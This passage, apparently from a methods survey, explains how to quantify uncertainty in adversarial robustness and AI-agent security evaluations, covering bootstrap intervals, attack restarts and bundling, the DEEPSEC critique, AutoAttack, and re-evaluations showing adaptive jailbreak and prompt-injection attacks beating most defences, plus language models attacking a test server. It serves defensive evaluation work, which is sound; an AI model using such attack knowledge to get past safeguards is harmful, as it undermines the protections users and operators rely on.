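*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 between trials of the same task in a pilot study. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts are made from 100 templates, ten per template, and results for prompts from the same template are equally correlated. The variance of the measured success rate is then 5.3 times what it would be with independent prompts, and the interval at a 50% success rate is ±7.1 points instead of ±3.1. The 1,000 prompts give about the same precision as 188 independent ones.

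The effect of clustering on the standard error varies widely across real benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors with and without an adjustment for clustering on two reading tests, in which several questions refer to the same passage. The adjustment tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by only 10% on the other. An evaluator can't tell from the number of clusters alone how much the adjustment will change the standard error.

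A common way to make the adjustment is the cluster bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different clusters:

1. Draw clusters at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some clusters will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every case in each cluster drawn, and recompute the success rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
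4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed rates as the 95% interval.

To compare two defences, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and computes the difference each time, which preserves the pairing.

Several agent-security papers from 2026 use this method. *When Consent Outlives Context* compares attacks on agents that have accumulated a long history with attacks on fresh ones. It resamples whole attack targets 2,000 times, keeping the paired results for each target together. For GPT-4.1, the accumulated history raised the attack success rate by 27.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 23.6 to 32.0. *Beyond Instruction Override* tests defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Its bootstrap resamples 90 whole cases 10,000 times and uses the same draws for every defence. *Why Trust Your Agent?* replayed the same 20 scenarios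 on five models, which gave 100 trials that were not fully independent. As a simpler check, it counted how many of the five models each scenario defeated and compared these counts between the two system designs.

Ten thousand bootstrap draws remove nearly all the randomness of the bootstrap itself, but they do not make up for a small number of clusters, because the information still comes from 90 cases. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even standard errors adjusted for clustering were too small on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size tested. The comparison somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the model it assumed, but the warning about small numbers of clusters still holds.

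The bootstrap also fails when no attack succeeds. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, no attack on Claude Sonnet 5 worked with or without the accumulated history, so every resample gave a difference of zero. The paper reports this result without a confidence interval. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, notes that when all clusters are identical, the bootstrap interval is a single point, but this is not evidence that there is no uncertainty. A cautious evaluator can return to the $3/n$ rule and count clusters instead of cases. If none of 90 independent clusters contains a success, the upper bound on the share of clusters with a success is about 3.3%.

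The uncertainty that a bootstrap interval covers depends on what is resampled. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates a detector that looks for signs of an attack in an agent's internal activity. Its bootstrap resamples 20 complete agent runs, and the paper states that the interval leaves out uncertainty from the detector's training and from the pool of attack templates. If all the attacks in a test use one template, resampling the runs cannot show how the result would change with a different template.

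### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All of these intervals are for a rate over randomly drawn inputs. Whether that rate matters to security depends on how freely the attacker can choose inputs.

In a made-up test of a chatbot with 1,000 harmful requests, 50 requests concern one topic, and attacks succeed on 40 of them. Attacks succeed on 38 of the other 950. The overall success rate is 7.8%, and the usual formula gives an interval of ±1.7 points. But an attacker who will accept an answer on any topic can target the weak one and succeed about 80% of the time. Adding more requests with the same mix of topics would narrow the interval around 7.8% but would not move it closer to this attacker's success rate.

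The average success rate is more relevant when the attacker can't choose the input. For example, a criminal with a particular piece of malware needs that file to get past the detector and can't swap it for an easier one. If the file resembles those in the test set, the average is a reasonable estimate of the criminal's chances. Carlini and colleagues note that errors on random inputs and on adversarially chosen ones can differ in impact, to an extent that depends on the domain. A threat model should therefore state whether the attacker can choose the starting input as well as alter it.

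If the attacker can choose the inputs, the evaluator can estimate the success rate on the weakest topic instead. In the chatbot example, that rate is 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. An evaluator who identifies the weakest of many topics from the results should confirm its rate on new requests, since the highest of many noisy rates is likely to be an overestimate. This approach also finds only weaknesses that the test's categories separate, and an attacker may find a narrower one.

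### The benchmark as the whole population

A more basic objection is that the test inputs may not be a random sample of any population. Researchers usually write the harmful requests themselves or select them from earlier lists. They can't sample at random from all the requests attackers might make, because nobody has a list of those. Miller deals with this by assuming that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" larger population. The mathematics requires this assumption, but the sample may still be unrepresentative.

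Some statisticians treat the benchmark as the entire population of interest. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the argument for doing so when the benchmark itself matters, for example when a researcher compares two models on the same published problems. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use those problems again, so differences in difficulty between them are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme example, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% every time, so an interval based on the binomial formula would describe uncertainty that doesn't exist when the problems are fixed.

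A formula from survey statistics connects the two views. If a sample of $n$ comes from a finite population of $N$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - n/N$. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) explains this correction in a discussion of combining human labels with machine predictions. Suppose a company has a fixed list of 1,000 prohibited requests and tests a random 500 of them. Its standard error is about 71% of the usual figure, and if it tests all 1,000, the standard error from the choice of requests is zero.

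The two views can give very different intervals for the same data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem. Pooling all the runs into one binomial calculation gave an interval that was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99. The interval for the fixed set of 99 is narrow because the only uncertainty is whether a model would answer the same problem differently on another run.

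A deterministic image classifier attacked with a fixed seed has no such variation. Its 52% on a published test set is exact for those images and that attack. Likewise, the attack broke model A on exactly 20 more of the 1,000 inputs than model B. A leaderboard that claims only to rank models on its own test set doesn't need an error bar for the choice of images.

Few security claims concern only the published images or requests. Attackers can use other inputs, and someone who cites the score to argue that a system is robust expects it to apply to those inputs too. The fixed-benchmark interval is too narrow for that purpose, and the usual interval depends on an assumption about where the inputs came from. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems available instead of a random sample. They call the larger population an "idealisation" and report intervals for both interpretations. *Beyond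 Detection* (2026), a test of whether language models can recognise social engineering during a conversation, resamples 20 scenario families written for the benchmark and cautions that the resulting intervals are not "population-level deployment guarantees".

An interval for a hand-written list is still useful because it estimates how much the score would vary if the same people wrote another list in the same way. A claimed improvement smaller than that variation could easily be due to the particular requests they included. But the interval doesn't account for kinds of requests that none of them thought of, and attackers have good reason to look for those.

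## Uncertainty from attacks that miss the worst case

The intervals for the choice of test inputs are calculated as if every attack result were correct, but only successful attacks are conclusive. If an attack breaks the model on an image, the evaluator has the altered image as proof. If the attack fails, the model may be robust on that image, or an adversarial example may exist that the attack didn't find.

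Attacks can miss failures, but they can't produce false ones (bugs and unreliable judges aside). The measured robust accuracy on a given set of inputs is therefore either correct or too high. The random choice of test images can push the score either way, and a larger test set reduces that error, but it doesn't reduce the error from missed adversarial examples. Repeating the attack can help with missed examples, but only if the evaluator combines the results correctly.

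### Twenty restarts of one attack

Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images with a randomised attack such as projected gradient descent. Every run breaks the same 400 images. Another 100 have adversarial examples that are harder to find, and each run breaks any given one of these with probability 0.2. The other 500 images have no adversarial examples, so the true robust accuracy is 50%.

A single run breaks 420 of the 1,000 images on average, which gives a robust accuracy of 58.0%. The number of difficult images it breaks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$, so the score's standard deviation across runs is only 0.4 percentage points. Averaging 20 runs reduces the standard error to less than 0.1 points, but the estimate is still 58.0%, 8 points above the true value of 50%. Including the uncertainty from the choice of images widens the 95% interval to between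 54.9% and 61.1%, which still excludes the true value.

The same 20 runs can give a much better estimate if the evaluator counts an image as broken when any run broke it, since an attacker needs only one working alteration per image. A difficult image survives all 20 runs with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so roughly one of the 100 difficult images remains unbroken. The combined robust accuracy is 50.1%.

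| Restarts combined | Average measured robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 0.40 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 56.4% | 0.48 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 53.3% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 51.1% | 0.31 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 50.1% | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The standard deviation is the spread the evaluator would see by repeating the whole procedure with the same number of restarts each time. Going from one restart to two makes the estimate more accurate but increases the spread, so the size of the error bar does not reliably show how far the estimate is from the true value.

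The general formulas show why. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one run breaks input $i$, and suppose that runs are independent. The average measured robust accuracy after $R$ restarts on $n$ inputs, and the standard deviation of the score from a single run, are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

An input that the attack never breaks adds nothing to the standard deviation, whether it is robust or has an adversarial example that this attack can't find. Suppose that 50 of the 500 apparently robust images have adversarial examples, but each run has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one for a given image. The true robust accuracy is then 45%. Twenty restarts will probably break none of the 50, and the measured value will still level off at about 50.1%.

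An evaluator who keeps the results of every restart can estimate how many more images another restart would break. To do this, they count the images that exactly one of the 20 restarts broke and divide by 20. Each of these images would have counted as robust without its one successful restart, so the result is the average number of images that one restart adds to the other 19. In the original example, there would be about six such images, so another restart would add about 0.3 of an image. That is a good reason to stop repeating this attack, but it is not evidence that a different attack would fail.

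### Counting the worst case for each input

Combining restarts is a special case of attack bundling, a term Goodfellow (2018) used in *New CleverHans Feature*. CleverHans is a software library of attacks, and the new feature ran several attacks on each input and kept the most successful one. Goodfellow wrote it in response to two common ways of reporting results that can make a defence look better than it is.

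Some papers only list the error rate under each attack. In Goodfellow's hypothetical example, a model makes errors on 3% of inputs under one attack, 11% under another and 99% under a third. The defence has failed, because an attacker would use the third attack. A reader could miss this by concluding that the defence works against two attacks out of three, or by averaging the rates to get 38%.

Other papers report the highest success rate in the list, here 99%. This is better, but it still understates the risk when different attacks break different inputs, as with the two attacks that each broke half of the test images. Goodfellow showed that it can understate the risk by nearly 100 percentage points. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 inputs, the highest success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries every attack succeeds on every input.

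The 20 restarts show the same problem on a smaller scale. Averaging the runs gives a robust accuracy of 58.0%. Reporting only the most successful run gives about 57.2%, which is hardly an improvement, because that run succeeds on fewer than 30 of the 100 difficult images. Taking the worst result for each image across all 20 runs gives 50.1%.

Bundling needn't take much more compute than running the attacks separately, since the evaluator can skip inputs that an earlier attack has broken, as AutoAttack does. But it assumes that the attacker can try many alterations and keep one that works. Goodfellow considered cases in which this might not hold. A service could ban accounts that seem to be experimenting, although an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment on the copy and submit only the final version. A more serious limit applies to an attacker who doesn't know the starting input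 in advance and has little time to alter it. If such an attacker has time for only one run of the attack in the example, 58.0% is the right estimate and the spread of 0.4 points is a sensible error bar. The choice between the average and the union therefore depends on how many attempts the threat model allows.

### The critique of DEEPSEC

Carlini's *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* discusses both attacks that miss the worst case and scores that vary between runs. Carlini argued that readers should disregard most of the results in the paper on DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and presented the critique as a poster at the conference that had accepted that paper.

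The first complaint is that DEEPSEC created adversarial examples for an undefended model and then replayed them on the defended ones. This tests whether adversarial examples transfer between models, not how well a defence holds up against someone trying to break it.

Carlini (2019) had already raised the issue in a GitHub thread titled *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. One of DEEPSEC's developers replied that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that "none of us can guarantee or prove" that it is the best one. That is correct, and it is why every attack-based score is only a bound. But it doesn't justify using an attack that ignores the defence, because that makes the bound looser. Carlini answered that security researchers had always judged robustness by adaptive attacks, and asked the developers to limit their conclusions to "transfer-only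 attacks" wherever they stated them.

Averaging made the results still harder to interpret. Carlini explained that a DEEPSEC robustness score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick one of three ways of measuring the size of an alteration at random, with probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%, and then pick a random attack of that type. The average also put the defences in the wrong order, because the defence with the best average on CIFAR-10 was one that earlier attacks had found to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on every measure of alteration size.

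To show why the missing error bars mattered, Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM, a simple one-step attack, 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With this much variation, Carlini wrote, many of the differences between attacks in DEEPSEC's results would not be statistically significant.

Carlini doesn't say what varied between the 16 runs. It could have been the choice of images, some random step in the attack, or the model itself. The 6.8 points are good evidence that a single run of this experiment was unreliable, but nobody can attribute them to a particular source without knowing what varied.

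Other figures for the same attack show that an error bar would have helped little. DEEPSEC's published success rate on its model for handwritten digits was 30.4%, close to the average of Carlini's 16 runs. Carlini then wrote a correct implementation of the attack, which succeeded 66% of the time on the same model. Assuming that the 16 runs also used this model, the standard error of their average is 1.7 points, and a 95% interval would run from about 29% to 36%. The correct implementation's success rate is almost five standard deviations above the average. More runs of the faulty implementation would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong success rate.

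DEEPSEC had the same problem with three other attacks. It reported success rates of 75.6% and 82.4% for two stronger attacks that had reached 100% in earlier work, and 76% for another attack that reached 95% when Carlini used the official implementation. In one comparison, an attack's 39% success rate came from 134 images and another's 16.3% came from 1,000, because the experimenters had kept only the images that fooled the undefended model. The two rates aren't comparable, however narrow their error bars are.

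An anomaly in DEEPSEC's results could have warned the developers without any new attack. An attacker who could change each pixel in an image of a digit by up to 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) succeeded less often than one limited to 0.2. This is impossible for a true worst case, because the larger limit also allows every change of up to 0.2. The attack with the larger limit must have missed adversarial examples. An evaluator can run this check on any set of results without repeated runs.

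### Small spreads on RobustBench

The 6.8-point spread is far from typical of modern image evaluations. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, including the CIFAR-10 model with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points. The standard deviations for the other three were 0.000, 0.010 and 0.018 points. The software version can matter more than the random seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, different versions changed the same model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 points.

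A standard deviation of 0.016 points is about what we would see if the attack had a 50% chance of breaking each of ten images in any run and the outcome for the other 9,990 were certain. Four seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but AutoAttack evidently breaks nearly the same images each time. For these models, reporting the spread across attack seeds is hardly worth the computing time, which was almost 12 hours per run for the first model.

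Whether another attack would break more images depends on the model. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench paper, the research groups that built them had also run an additional attack, which lowered the robust accuracy by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. Many researchers have tried to break the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, and their results have almost converged, with the best two attacks from different papers differing by only 0.03 points. This agreement is much better evidence than a small spread between seeds, because the attacks differ in more than their random numbers.

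For another model on the leaderboard, the developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that one part of AutoAttack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs, fooled the model on many images where the white-box parts failed, although white-box attacks have more information and should normally do at least as well. They ran the random search again with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. The developers' figure was therefore too high by at least 45 points, and the first AutoAttack figure by at least 11.

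Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever the random search lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. Each valid result is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lowest one should stand even if a later evaluation gives a higher number.

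AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy even for ordinary robust models. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to choose the steps of an attack and combined it with a better way of choosing starting points. The resulting attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 12 defended models they studied, so the differences are unlikely to be random.

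### Testing an attack on a planted weakness

When an attack fails, the evaluator wants to know whether the attack could have found a solution if one existed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to check this by giving the attack a problem that is known to have a solution. They argue that a reader should be able to reject a weak evaluation without breaking the defence, just as a reader can reject a proof that contains a mistake without showing that the theorem is false.

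For a typical image classifier, the test has four steps:

1. Take a test image and generate two groups of randomly altered copies, one well inside the allowed range of alterations and one at its edge.
2. Keep the defended network as it is except for the last layer. Train a new last layer that gives the original image and the inner group one label and the edge group another. The edge copies are now adversarial examples for the original image, since they are within the allowed range and get a different label.
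3. Run the original attack on this modified network, and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
4. Repeat for many images. The share of images on which the attack succeeds is its test score.

If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips the image, because the planted weakness might not exist. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the weakness was too easy to find, and a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

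Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, with a pass mark of 0.95. The original evaluations of 11 failed. Earlier researchers had broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its developers' attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of images. Correcting the evaluation code and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 gave the attack a perfect score on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to at most 1%. The other defence, which tried to detect and reject adversarial examples, had a reported robust accuracy of 99% against an attack that ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced this to below 12%.

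The first of these evaluations was off by at least 59 points, but the usual interval for sampling error would have been about ±1 point if the evaluation used 10,000 images.

The figure of 11 out of 13 measures how often the test catches a faulty evaluation, because all 13 defences turned out to be much less robust than their developers had reported. It doesn't estimate the share of published evaluations that are too weak. With 13 cases, the Wilson interval for the detection rate is 58% to 96%.

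The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because its modified network always labels the unaltered image correctly. In the other, random search found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, so even a poor attack could pass.

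The test can also be too strict, since four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences failed it too. The breaks they demonstrated are valid regardless of the test, but a better attack might lower the robust accuracy even more. The choice of attack can make a large difference. In an example from Zimmermann and colleagues, three attacks on the same defence gave robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%.

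They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, and the evaluator can make it harder or easier to find by changing the number of altered copies or the position of the boundary between the groups, so the test score can't be converted into an error bar for robust accuracy. But it can show that an attack misses known weaknesses, which repeated runs on the original model can't do.

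### Gaps in later re-evaluations

Evaluations have continued to overestimate robustness by large margins. The developers of Sabre, a defence, claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces this result to a bug in their evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced the robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a new component, but the revised version had another bug. Correcting one more line brought its robust accuracy below that of the baseline.

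Defences for language models have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 recent defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) and against malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

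The published gaps aren't a suitable basis for correcting a new defence's reported robustness, for example by subtracting a typical number of points. Researchers tend to re-evaluate defences that look suspicious, and a failed attempt to break one is less likely to become a paper. For the models at the top of RobustBench, where outside evaluation is routine, the known gaps are a few hundredths of a point. A new defence could have a large gap or a small one, and its developers' error bars would look much the same in both cases.

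An evaluator can report the result more honestly as an upper bound with its conditions stated, such as "robust accuracy of at most 50.1% on these 1,000 images, under these four attacks with 20 restarts each". A graph of robust accuracy against the number of restarts would show whether the attacks were still finding new failures when the evaluator stopped.

### Estimating the maximum from random samples

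Statisticians have methods for estimating extremes that they haven't observed, such as the highest flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied these methods to adversarial examples. Their CLEVER score is an estimate of how far an attacker would have to move an image before the model's answer could change.

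The idea is to compare the model's safety margin with the steepest slope nearby. Let $g(x)$ be the amount by which the model's score for the correct label exceeds its score for some other label, so that the model prefers the other label when $g$ falls below zero. If $g$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance around the image $x_0$, an alteration smaller than

$$\frac{g(x_0)}{L}$$

can't reduce the margin to zero. For example, a margin of 6 and a maximum slope of 3 would guarantee safety up to a distance of 2. The difficulty is that $L$ is itself a worst case. Weng and colleagues estimate it by measuring the slope at many random points near the image, recording the largest slope in each batch, and fitting an extreme-value distribution to these batch maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of $L$.

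The formula guarantees a safe distance, and therefore a lower bound on robustness like a certificate, only if $L$ is at least as large as the true maximum slope. If the estimate of $L$ is too low, the computed distance is too large.

Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that the CLEVER score fails on the same kind of defence that makes ordinary attacks fail. Suppose a model first rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the slope is zero at almost every point. All the random samples then have a slope of zero, so the estimated maximum slope is zero and the model appears to withstand changes of any size. But a change that pushes some of the values over a rounding threshold can alter the model's answer.

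Weng and colleagues responded with an extension that replaces steps such as rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. This handles the example, but the evaluator has to know that the model contains such a step and choose a suitable approximation, much as an adaptive attacker would.

An error bar on the CLEVER score wouldn't solve the problem. In the rounding example, every repetition gives the same answer, so the spread is zero. Estimating a maximum from a sample works only if the sampled values indicate what the extreme ones are like. Flood records may satisfy this assumption. An attacker, though, looks for small regions where a model behaves differently than it does nearby, and random samples may never land in one.

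### Repeated trials in fuzzing and penetration testing

Other areas of security research do recommend repeated trials and averages. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. It recommends running each fuzzer many times and comparing the results with a statistical test, because the same fuzzer can find very different numbers of bugs from one run to the next. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 more recent papers and found that many still disregarded the advice on statistical tests.

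This advice doesn't conflict with worst-case counting, because fuzzing papers usually assess the attack tool. Someone choosing between two fuzzers wants to know how many bugs each will find in a typical run, so the estimand is the average over runs, and a lucky run by one fuzzer would be misleading. But if 20 runs find 20 different bugs, the developer of the program under test has 20 bugs to fix, even though the average run found only one.

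The same goes for attacks on machine-learning models. In the example with 1,000 images, a paper introducing the attack should report that one run breaks 42.0% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A paper introducing the defence could use the same data but should report the combined result of all 20 runs.

Automated penetration testing, in which a language model tries to break into a computer system, can show how unreliable a single attempt is. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older or smaller language models 100 times each against a purpose-built server with three services, each with a known weakness. Earlier studies typically used one to ten runs per model.

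| Model | Runs that broke into all three services | 95% Wilson interval | Runs that broke into none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 | 51% to 70% | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 | 46% to 65% | 0 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 of 100 | 18% to 34% | 21 |

The result for Claude Sonnet 4 needs a correction before anyone compares it with the others. An outage at its provider cut short 39 of its runs, and all 61 remaining runs succeeded completely. The interval from 51% to 70% also assumes the runs were independent, but one outage affected many of them. The comparison is weaker still because Claude Sonnet 4 ran with a setting that made its output more random than the other models', and because the server was rebuilt between the second and third batches. The intervals don't cover variation between targets, since every run attacked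 the same server design.

Erdem's server works much like a planted weakness. All three services were vulnerable in every run, so any failure to break in was the attacker's failure. A company that tested this server once with qwen2.5-coder:14b would have had about a 21% chance of finding no way in, and might have concluded that the server was secure. With three independent runs, the chance that all of them would miss is about 1%.

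That calculation assumes the runs are independent, and attacks often aren't. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's large-scale attacks on a given target, such as those by worms or botnets, typically all fail or all succeed. Many copies of one attack may therefore provide little more information than a single copy.

Erdem's results show that repeating runs with one model can leave an attack untested. In 57% of its runs, qwen2.5-coder:14b tried login details it had found on one service on another, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never did, in 100 runs each. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of how much of the earlier conversation it could still see. But a tester who used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most successful model overall, would have had 100 consistent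 runs and no evidence about whether reused passwords were a weakness.

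## Uncertainty from the training seed

Published estimates of how much robustness scores vary between training seeds range from 0.13 to 28.9 percentage points. Part of that range reflects real differences between training methods, and part comes from how the experimenters measured the variation.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seeds

The largest figure comes from Le and Cao, who trained small four-layer networks on two collections of images. One was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the other was pictures of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost. For each collection, they trained ten networks with identical settings except for the seed, which ran from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. They stopped training each network once its accuracy on the test images reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for Mars.

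They then ran a verifier on the first 100 test images from each collection. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no alteration up to a given size can change the network's answer. Theirs had won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, and they gave it five minutes per image. Only completed proofs count, so a low score can mean either that a network has many adversarial examples or that proofs about it are hard to find. The published results don't separate the two, but judging by the competition's records, a longer time limit would probably have changed little.

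The digit networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were as much as 83 points apart. Scores spread evenly between 0% and 100% would also have a standard deviation of about 28.9 points, so knowing the training recipe barely helped predict the next network's score. For the Mars networks, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

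The contrast with ordinary accuracy is partly due to the stopping rule. A network that stops training as soon as it passes 99.4% accuracy will usually finish just above that, whatever its seed. The rule makes the comparison of robustness fairer, but 0.057 points therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy varies in normal training. Some seeds also reach the threshold sooner than others, so the networks may have had different amounts of training, which could itself affect their robustness.

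### Comparing the spread with published improvements

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers from 2019 to 2026 on improving certified robustness, and recorded the largest improvement in each. The improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Every improvement was smaller than the largest spread on either image collection, so Le and Cao call such results "likely unconvincing".

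They supported this with a chi-square test of whether the true standard deviation across seeds exceeds a given value. For the digits, the evidence that it exceeds even the largest published improvement, 9.85 points, is overwhelming. For Mars, the evidence that it exceeds the second-largest, 8.5 points, is significant (p = 0.046), but the evidence that it exceeds the largest is not (p = 0.17). The Mars evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest, because 11.8 points was the largest of six spreads, one for each size of alteration. The other five spreads were between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 published improvements are larger than all five.

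A more serious problem is that the experiment used a different kind of network from the surveyed papers. Le and Cao trained theirs in the ordinary way, which rewards correct answers and takes no account of an attacker, while the surveyed papers are about methods for making networks certifiably robust. Ordinary training doesn't directly control certified robustness, so it isn't surprising that this robustness varies between seeds. It might vary much less under a method that trains for it, but the experiment can't show whether that is true of any of the 11 methods.

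The comparison also uses the wrong statistic. If two methods have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, and a researcher trains $k$ models with each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

With one model per method, the standard error of the difference is $1.41\sigma$, so comparing the improvement with $\sigma$ is too lenient. With ten models per method, it is $0.45\sigma$, and an improvement smaller than $\sigma$ can be well established. The survey records whether each paper reported an interval, but not the number of models trained.

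A difference $d$ equals two standard errors when each method has $k = 8\sigma^2/d^2$ models. The largest improvement in the survey, 9.85 points, therefore requires 69 models per method if the spread is 28.9 points, 12 if it is 11.8 and three if it is 6. These are minimum figures, because with only a few models the threshold for significance is higher than two standard errors.

The spread between seeds also depends on the size of the allowed alteration. When the alteration is tiny, the verifier can certify nearly every image for every network, and when it is large, it can certify almost none, so the seeds hardly differ at either extreme. Le and Cao chose sizes in between, where the score changes fast. For the digits, average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a size of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each step of 0.001. A network could therefore be a standard deviation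 above or below average at 0.007 just because its curve is shifted by about 0.001, or one seventh of the alteration size.

The same rough calculation gives a similar answer for Mars. At an alteration size of 0.0007, average certified robustness was falling by about 7 points for each step of 0.0001, so the standard deviation of 6.3 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.00009, or 13% of that size. The digit networks may have had a much larger spread mainly because their curve was steeper. The 28.9 points still matter to a buyer whose threat model allows alterations of exactly 0.007, but a paper that reported the size of alteration each network could withstand would show a much less alarming spread of roughly 14%.

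### Seed effects and test noise

The test used only 100 images, so a score near 50% has a binomial standard error of 5 points. Ten networks with the same true robustness could therefore have scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points, if each succeeded on an unrelated set of images. Le and Cao don't estimate how much of their spread comes from the small test set, but their published figures are enough for a rough calculation.

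They split the 100 images into the first 50 and the last 50, and calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves. If the spread were only luck with particular images, the correlation would be close to zero. If it came entirely from real differences between the networks, the correlation would be close to 1. A formula that psychologists use to judge the reliability of tests, the Spearman–Brown formula, converts the correlation $r$ between two halves into the share $\lambda$ of the variance in full-test scores that is due to real differences:

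$$\lambda = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Multiplying the observed standard deviation by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ gives an estimate of the spread due to the seed alone. In the table below, the last column and the binomial limits are calculated from Le and Cao's results, and all spreads are in percentage points.

| Images and alteration size | Average certified robustness | Observed spread | Most that test noise alone would allow | Correlation between halves | Estimated spread from seeds |
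|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 | 22.2 |
| Digits, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 | 28.8 |
| Digits, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 | 20.3 |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 | 5.7 |
| Mars, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.416 | 3.8 |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 | 4.1 |
| Mars, 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.455 | 5.0 |
| Mars, 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.576 | 5.1 |
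| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 | 10.9 |

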